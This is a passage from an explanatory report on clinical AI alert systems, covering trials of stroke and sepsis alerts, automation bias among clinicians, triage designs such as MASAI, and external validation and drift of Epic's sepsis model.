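| Living independently at 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment, patients reached thrombectomy 11.2 minutes sooner (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2). They received the clot-dissolving drug at slightly different times, but this difference was not statistically significant, probably because doctors can decide on the drug from an earlier, simpler scan. The difference in patients' independence was not significant either, and the trial was far too small to detect the modest benefit that treatment 11 minutes sooner might have.

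The time saved is much too small to explain the fall in deaths. The typical patient arrived more than two hours after last being well and then waited about another hour and a half, so the eleven minutes saved were about a twentieth of the total. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation. Patients in the later group had slightly fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery, and with only 57 deaths in all, chance differences in which patients arrived could explain much of the fall.

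The alert also came with a phone app that let the whole team view the scan and message one another. Specialists could prepare at the same time instead of waiting for each other's calls, and everyone could see how fast the others were responding. The app may have contributed more to the gain than detecting the clot did.

*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found faster treatment with the same product. It compared 84 patients treated before July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards at a single stroke centre, and one author works for Viz.ai. Stroke centres continually try to shorten treatment times because their accreditation depends on them, so a before-and-after comparison over four years will tend to overstate the effect of software introduced partway through. The Houston trial is better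 evidence because it lasted 14 months and found no trend towards faster treatment within either period.

### Twenty seconds on an emergency call

When someone collapses at home, the dispatcher on the phone has to recognise a cardiac arrest and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate every second. When the model detected a possible arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert or send a full cardiac arrest response at once.

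The model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months. The researchers randomised 5,242 of them and analysed the 654 that were eligible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% of 336 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the share of callers who received instructions for chest compressions barely differed.

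The model detected 85.0% of arrests across all calls, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the group with visible alerts, it raised the alarm about twenty seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and it flagged 22 arrests that the dispatcher never recognised. The first two measures, accuracy and time to alert, therefore improved, but the third did not change. Few studies show so directly that a faster alert does not guarantee a faster response.

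Two features of the trial make its result less damning. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so the alerts could not have produced so large a gain even if they had led dispatchers to recognise every arrest. The trial could easily have missed a true improvement of two or three points. Dispatchers also had some reason to be sceptical, because only 17.8% of the model's alerts were for real arrests. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased the city's urgent dispatches by 2.7%, a trade-off many people would accept for a condition that kills within minutes.

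### Where the time is lost

Much of the delay in treating sepsis comes after clinicians already suspect it. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested reminders for patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of missing the recommended three-hour package of tests and treatment. Researchers randomly assigned 670 patients to have their clinicians paged with a reminder and 707 to usual care. Clinicians ordered the full package for 29.6% of patients in the paged group, compared with 21.1% under usual care, and 22.7% of patients received it on time, compared with 17.1%. In the paged group, staff did not carry out all the orders for nearly a quarter of the patients with complete orders. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without.

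Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to measure, in nearly real time, whether physicians were meeting the US government's standard for sepsis care. In this trial of 301 patients, compliance was 82.9% with this feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The feedback did not significantly affect admissions to intensive care or deaths within 30 days.

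The median time to antibiotics ranges from 71 to 359 minutes in published studies. *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department* attributes the differences to slow diagnosis, computerised ordering and crowding, but an alert can do little about crowding.

Who receives the alert may matter as much as how early it comes. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) covers 637 cases of sepsis at a Brazilian hospital that changed its warning system over ten years. The median time from triage to diagnosis was 19 hours and 20 minutes at first, 12 hours and 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand, and 2 hours and 10 minutes when the computer sent alerts to the hospital's telephone operators, who passed them on. Sepsis care in general surely improved over those ten years, but that is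 unlikely to explain the whole drop from half a day to two hours.

Some of the largest time savings in stroke care involve no software. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* compared routines across Dutch hospitals. Sharing scans online was associated with a reduction of about 8 minutes in the time from arrival to thrombectomy, and assessing patients in the treatment room with a reduction of 13. Letting either the neurologist or the specialist who removes the clot approve the procedure, instead of requiring both, was associated with an estimated reduction of 19 minutes. Only three hospitals worked that way, and the interval runs from 2 to 29 minutes, but requiring a second approval may add more time than the AI alert in Houston saved.

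This also changes how to count *t*, the review time in the inequality for when a check is worth its delay. Review harms the patient only if it delays treatment. If a doctor reads the chart while a nurse takes blood and the pharmacist prepares the drug, a five-minute check may cause no delay. But if everyone waits for the doctor's approval before starting, the check delays treatment by the full five minutes, plus however long it takes to reach the doctor.

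Mortality is hard to study because the trials are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a simple trial needs about 27,000 patients. A trial with 600 patients could reliably detect only a fall from 10% to about 4%, which no alert is likely to achieve. A trial of that size therefore provides very little evidence about deaths, whether it finds no effect or a dramatic reduction.

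Larger trials also become harder to run as hospitals come to regard a tool as normal care. The researchers in Houston decided against randomising individual patients partly because the FDA had already cleared the software and because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had begun paying hospitals extra to use it. They were reluctant to withhold it for long.

In all of the clinical trials, a person still decided whether to treat. The trials tested whether warning that person sooner helps, and sometimes it does. None compared a system that acts at once with one whose output a clinician reviews first, so even the trials in which earlier warnings helped are not evidence that skipping the review would save more lives.

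## Can a person short of time catch the machine's errors?

Since no trial has compared acting at once with reviewing first, the case for review before action depends largely on *c*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. Researchers can estimate *c* by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, such as giving antibiotics to a patient without an infection because an alert fired. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Alert fatigue, the opposite failure, leads people to dismiss good advice. One tool can cause all of these problems in a hospital, because staff may ignore most of its alerts and still relax about patients it hasn't flagged.

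### Wrong advice about scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

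In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI's marks. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, marks hidden | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, marks visible |
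|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The false marks didn't change how often very experienced readers called a brain scan normal, although that result comes from only 30 readings.

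Dratsch's figures probably don't carry over directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the gap could be due to harder images. The AI's 30% error rate was high, and readers who met fewer errors might trust the software more and catch a smaller share of them, so real performance could be better or worse. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time.

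Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied errors of omission using a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) alone but 39% (five or six) with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second in these cases with the AI.

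This matters because the inequality leaves out patients the model never flags. If a reader looks less carefully because the software flagged nothing, those patients may be worse off than they would have been without it.

False marks did no such harm in this study. When the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with the AI and 21% without it. Taib and colleagues therefore suggest that makers focus on missing fewer cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false mark. But marks take time to check, and the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set was also unusual because the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in it.

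### Explanations that didn't help

The fourth criterion in US law assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested one version of this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of sudden breathing failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

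| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% correct | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model only slightly, and that reduction could be due to chance. They should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some showed that the model relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

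Without explanations, the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a tool that behaved like the biased model in more than about a fifth of cases would lower their accuracy overall. The study doesn't rule out that better explanations would help. A highlighted region shows where the model found something but not why it mattered, and a sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is over 80" might have alerted more clinicians to the bias.

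### Doctors and language models

Language models write fluently, which may make their mistakes harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

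Physicians who received error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received bad advice on three of their six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, it was right about 62% of the time on the other three. Dratsch's radiologists did much worse, but these physicians had over twelve minutes per case, and some presumably never read the bad advice.

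Doctors can also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, found a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors who didn't have it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A hospital that trains its staff to be more sceptical may therefore raise *w*, the harm from overruling correct outputs, as well as *c*.

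The evidence from real patients is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, so the physicians who received the assessment probably weren't copying it. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors.

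### Ten seconds per image

Most of these experiments cannot show the effect of time pressure because all their participants worked under the same amount of it. For example, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gave every participant two minutes per case. Only one of the experiments on clinicians described here varied the time pressure.

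In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The staff worked first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model that was often inaccurate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%.

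In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a person who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the cutoff. In 29 others, the AI corrected a person's mistake. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average but made the yes-or-no decisions slightly worse. Some people might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled people.

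These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. But people's errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Under time pressure, people also moved closer to the AI's figure in general, which helps when the AI is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced staff relied less on the AI, while people who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

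This only partly supports the FDA's claim that urgency worsens automation bias. Nineteen reversals per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure on how often they happen. A countdown on one image also poorly imitates the pressure in an emergency department, which comes from other patients and constant interruptions.

### When most warnings are false

In the silent trial of Epic's second sepsis model, about one alert in nine was for a patient with sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about eight times in nine and catch every false alarm, but the hospital would get no benefit from the model. Catching a high share of false alarms is therefore of little use unless the reviewer also acts on the true alerts.

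People seem to respond less as they receive more alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that 112 primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further.

A better model won't necessarily solve this. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. It also describes hospitals where staff must explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. A busy doctor can then save time by agreeing, whether or not they trust the software, and training on automation bias won't remove that incentive.

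In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, published in The Hospitalist, two hospital doctors disagree about the overall effect of alerts on doctors' judgment. Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert suggested infection, although the patient's condition did not clearly support it, and others hesitate to override a recommendation. Brodkin replies that doctors without alerts also fix on their first idea and miss things, especially when tired, and that an alert can make them reconsider. Both can be right, since an alert may correct one doctor's first impression and mislead another doctor.

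### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the software, and regular use might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

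*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) says that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

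Zhou's main objection is that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without the software were chosen at random. If doctors used it for the patients they expected to have growths, detection among the rest would fall even if the doctors had lost no skill. The study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection slightly.

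Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue instead that doctors who rely on software to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmless as long as they can still manage when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the question needs proper trials.

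In a three-year Japanese study, detection without the software kept improving, which is evidence against a lasting loss of skill. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without the software. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese study was also observational, so the patients examined with and without the software may have differed.

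The Polish result is a good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is too weak to show that AI makes them worse. It is also unknown whether the same thing would happen to emergency doctors who use a sepsis or stroke alert.

### Feeling responsible with one option

Review might be worth having even if it catches few errors, because it leaves a person responsible for the decision. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in that position feel responsible. They recruited 274 people online to watch ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble, with up to seven seconds to choose an action each time. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI blocked those it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all the available actions.

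The correct action was available in each of the first nine videos, but every action in the last one led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group did not hold the developer more responsible.

That group also decided faster and crashed less often in the first nine videos. Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so the safety benefit appeared only when the overseer had no choice to make. A hospital could likewise speed up an approval by reducing it to one button, but the doctor who presses it may no longer feel that the decision is theirs.

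Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, so a formal right to refuse may mean little in practice. Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding a second, obviously bad option to make the choice look real. The participants were not professionals, and nobody was in danger. The experiment also measured feelings, and a doctor who feels blameless may still be liable or be blamed by a jury.

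### Judging the case first

One remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the software's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on another answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first didn't make them slower, perhaps because they had to read the image anyway.

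The remedy therefore reduces the AI's influence without making people better at telling good advice from bad. It suits a tool that is often wrong better than one that is usually right. The test involved no decisions about human patients, and the method can't work for an alert meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was examining. Doctors would also lose several minutes per patient if they had to start from scratch on each sepsis alert.

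Recording a person's first answer at least lets others see the software's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their first readings. When they changed only their level of confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. This suggests that the AI reassured them rather than prompting them to look at the image again.

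### Showing how doubtful the advice is

Software can also flag recommendations that a doctor should doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate and serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a score. The score was the average of ratings of the recommendation by three language models from different families.

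Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reading a colour takes a second or two, and the three ratings can run in the background, so the signals should add little delay. But the trial used no real patients, and it tested the signals together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light accounts for the gain. Other models may also detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors they would have made themselves. If all three make the same mistake as the original model, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than having no light.

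### Sending a person only the doubtful cases

Checking everything can be a poor use of a reviewer's time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to focus on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses.

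*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* applied this idea to chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were suddenly failing to supply enough oxygen. Physicians and an AI judged whether each image showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Physicians alone judged 80.8% of the images correctly, and the AI alone 84.7%. When the AI decided the clear cases and left the uncertain ones to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%, and the AI could handle up to 79% of the images by itself. This approach would save time, but the researchers calculated these results from existing images, without affecting anyone's treatment.

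Letting software decide how much human review each case gets has worked well in a trial of breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report 44% fewer readings than under the usual two-reader system, and 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and screening results can wait for days.

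In urgent care, sending reviewers only the cases the software marks as uncertain would remove the delay for most patients and leave reviewers more time for the rest. This depends on the software reliably flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. Reviewers would not see errors made with high confidence, and a model with a hidden bias may assign high confidence to exactly the patients it misjudges.

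### Letting the machine check the clinician

The clinician can also decide first and have software check for mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI language model. It checks the clinician's notes at several points during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it found no problems, yellow comes with advice the clinician can ignore, and red comes with a warning the clinician must look at before continuing.

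*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Over time they also triggered fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the tool rather than losing their skills.

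This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it comes from ordinary care. But the raters worked from the clinicians' notes, and some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, since the tool prompts clinicians to write down what they left out. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. Later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

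The design suits time-critical work because treatment doesn't have to wait for the software, and a green signal takes the clinician almost no time. False red warnings do take time, and too many would bring back alert fatigue. The design also helps only if the software is right about something the clinician has missed and the clinician believes it. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a similar backup, and it did not measurably help them recognise cardiac arrests. Penda's managers had to coach staff and track whether they acted on red warnings before the tool made much difference.

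## Can testing and monitoring replace the check on each case?

All of these remedies keep a clinician close to the decision. When nobody has time to check each alert, a hospital has to rely on knowing how often the system is wrong overall, and for which patients. The hospital can use these error rates to decide whether acting on all such alerts would do more good than harm, although a doctor can't use them to work out whether a particular alert is correct.

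### An outside test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021. Such a test uses patients from a place or period that the developers did not use to build the model. The researchers examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis. They set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged 33% of the stays that involved sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

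Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of these and missed 44. It also flagged 159 stays without sepsis, so a doctor who checked all 181 flagged stays would find sepsis in about one in eight. If the hospital had picked 181 stays at random, it would have found about 12 of the 66 with sepsis.

The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

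University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for "predicting" something the doctor had already worked out. The Michigan researchers excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

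The model even used antibiotic orders as an input, as Wong and colleagues point out. A later study tested it using only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis, and found it no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). This is arguably a worse result for urgent care than the 33%, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects anything. Checking each case would probably never reveal this fault, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis when the alert arrives will think the software works well.

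Jercich reports that Epic objected to the threshold used in the 2021 study. The company said the researchers had chosen a low one, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also said each health system had to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and would then have missed more. The choice of threshold also does not explain the low AUC.

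Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That figure comes from the study, which counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not receive antibiotics promptly. There were about four a week, and earlier treatment could have helped some of them. But the model flagged 38 patients for each of the 183.

The result doesn't seem peculiar to Michigan. Tuttle and colleagues report that AUCs in outside tests of this model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that five of Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that results varied widely, so a hospital can't safely rely on the maker's figures or on another hospital's.

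### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, as Dutta and colleagues describe. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
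| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

The sensitivity of 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour as too erratic unless a blood count has come back. At Michigan these patients made up 30.1% of all patients with sepsis, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of the total. Patients who already have sepsis when they arrive may be the ones most harmed by a delay.

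In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### From old records to live patients

A hospital can find many such faults before the software affects anyone. The cheapest test is to run the model on the hospital's past records, leaving out scores produced after a clinician had acted. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known ways the product fails, and to check results for separate groups of patients as well as the average. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no large differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group.

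Old records can include information that the software would not have had at the time. For example, a blood result may carry the time when a nurse drew the sample, even though the software would not have received it until an hour later. A silent trial, like the one Dutta and colleagues ran, avoids this problem because the model uses only the data that has arrived. It also shows how many alerts staff would get on a Saturday night. The rarer the condition, the longer the trial has to run. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. At the sepsis rate in Wong and colleagues' study, that means roughly 11,000 stays, which a large hospital might see in a month or two and a small one in a year.

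The hospital can then choose a threshold based on how many alerts its staff can handle. At the setting used in Dutta and colleagues' trial, the model flagged 211 of every 1,000 visits. An emergency department with 200 visits a day would have about 42 flagged patients, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take three and a half hours a day. If nobody has that time, the hospital should raise the threshold or hire someone, because otherwise staff will ignore alerts and in effect set their own threshold.

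A high AUC isn't enough to decide whether testing can replace the check on each case. Among Wong and colleagues' four sites, the one with the highest AUC (0.92) had a positive predictive value of 20%, while another with an AUC of 0.85 had 26%. Sepsis was more than three times as common at the second site, so a larger share of its alerts were correct.

A limited launch comes next, perhaps in one department with a doctor checking every output. This is mainly to find out what people do with the alerts, which a silent trial can't show. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that NHS staff built from problems they met when introducing AI, mostly software that looks for fractures on X-rays. They drew partly on a study of cases where the clinician and the software disagreed. Such cases are a good place to start looking for errors, because at least one of the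 two must be wrong, but they won't reveal mistakes that both make.

Local validation may improve a system's performance. *Clinical Domain* credits it for the results of a sepsis system at the Cleveland Clinic, which identified 46% more cases than older tools over more than 760,000 patient encounters and produced a tenth as many false alerts. The software itself could also have been better than what it replaced, and these figures don't measure whether patients recovered.

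A hospital needs a controlled comparison to find that out, in which similar patients receive care with and without the tool. Few makers have done one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search may have missed trials that didn't name the product, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths. But even if Lunde missed nine out of ten studies, only about 2% of the devices would have this kind of evidence.

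### The MASAI trial

A trial can also test how much human checking a system needs. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, while the standard group always had two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

The first results showed fewer readings and more cancers found, but not how many cancers the new arrangement had missed. Nobody can count missed cancers on the day of the screening, because everyone believes the women who have them are healthy. The researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. In Sweden, most women go back after one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

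Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out an increase larger than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and describes the result as a 12% reduction. But with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and numbers that small are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

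The evidence that screening itself improved is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. But sensitivity, the share of cancers found, can overstate the benefit, because a programme can raise it by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The rate of interval cancers is therefore a more demanding measure.

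Screening isn't urgent, and a radiologist still read every image in the trial, so the results don't show that an urgent system can do without a human check. The software both sorted the mammograms and marked them, so the results also don't show whether a single reading would have been as safe without the marks.

However, the trial's design would transfer well. The researchers randomised the amount of human checking, decided beforehand how much worse a result they could accept, and followed the women the new system had cleared. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis or stroke tool and would learn about most missed cases within days instead of two years.

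### Drift

A trial tests one version of the software on one group of patients. A model's performance can then change as patients, practice or data change, even if nobody alters the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several causes of this change, known as drift, including new equipment, new coding systems and changes in how common a disease is.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020. The pandemic had filled the wards with patients who had fevers but no bacterial infection, and the model was raising too many false alerts. Those alerts were hard to miss, but staff would be much less likely to notice a model that gradually stopped flagging people who needed treatment.

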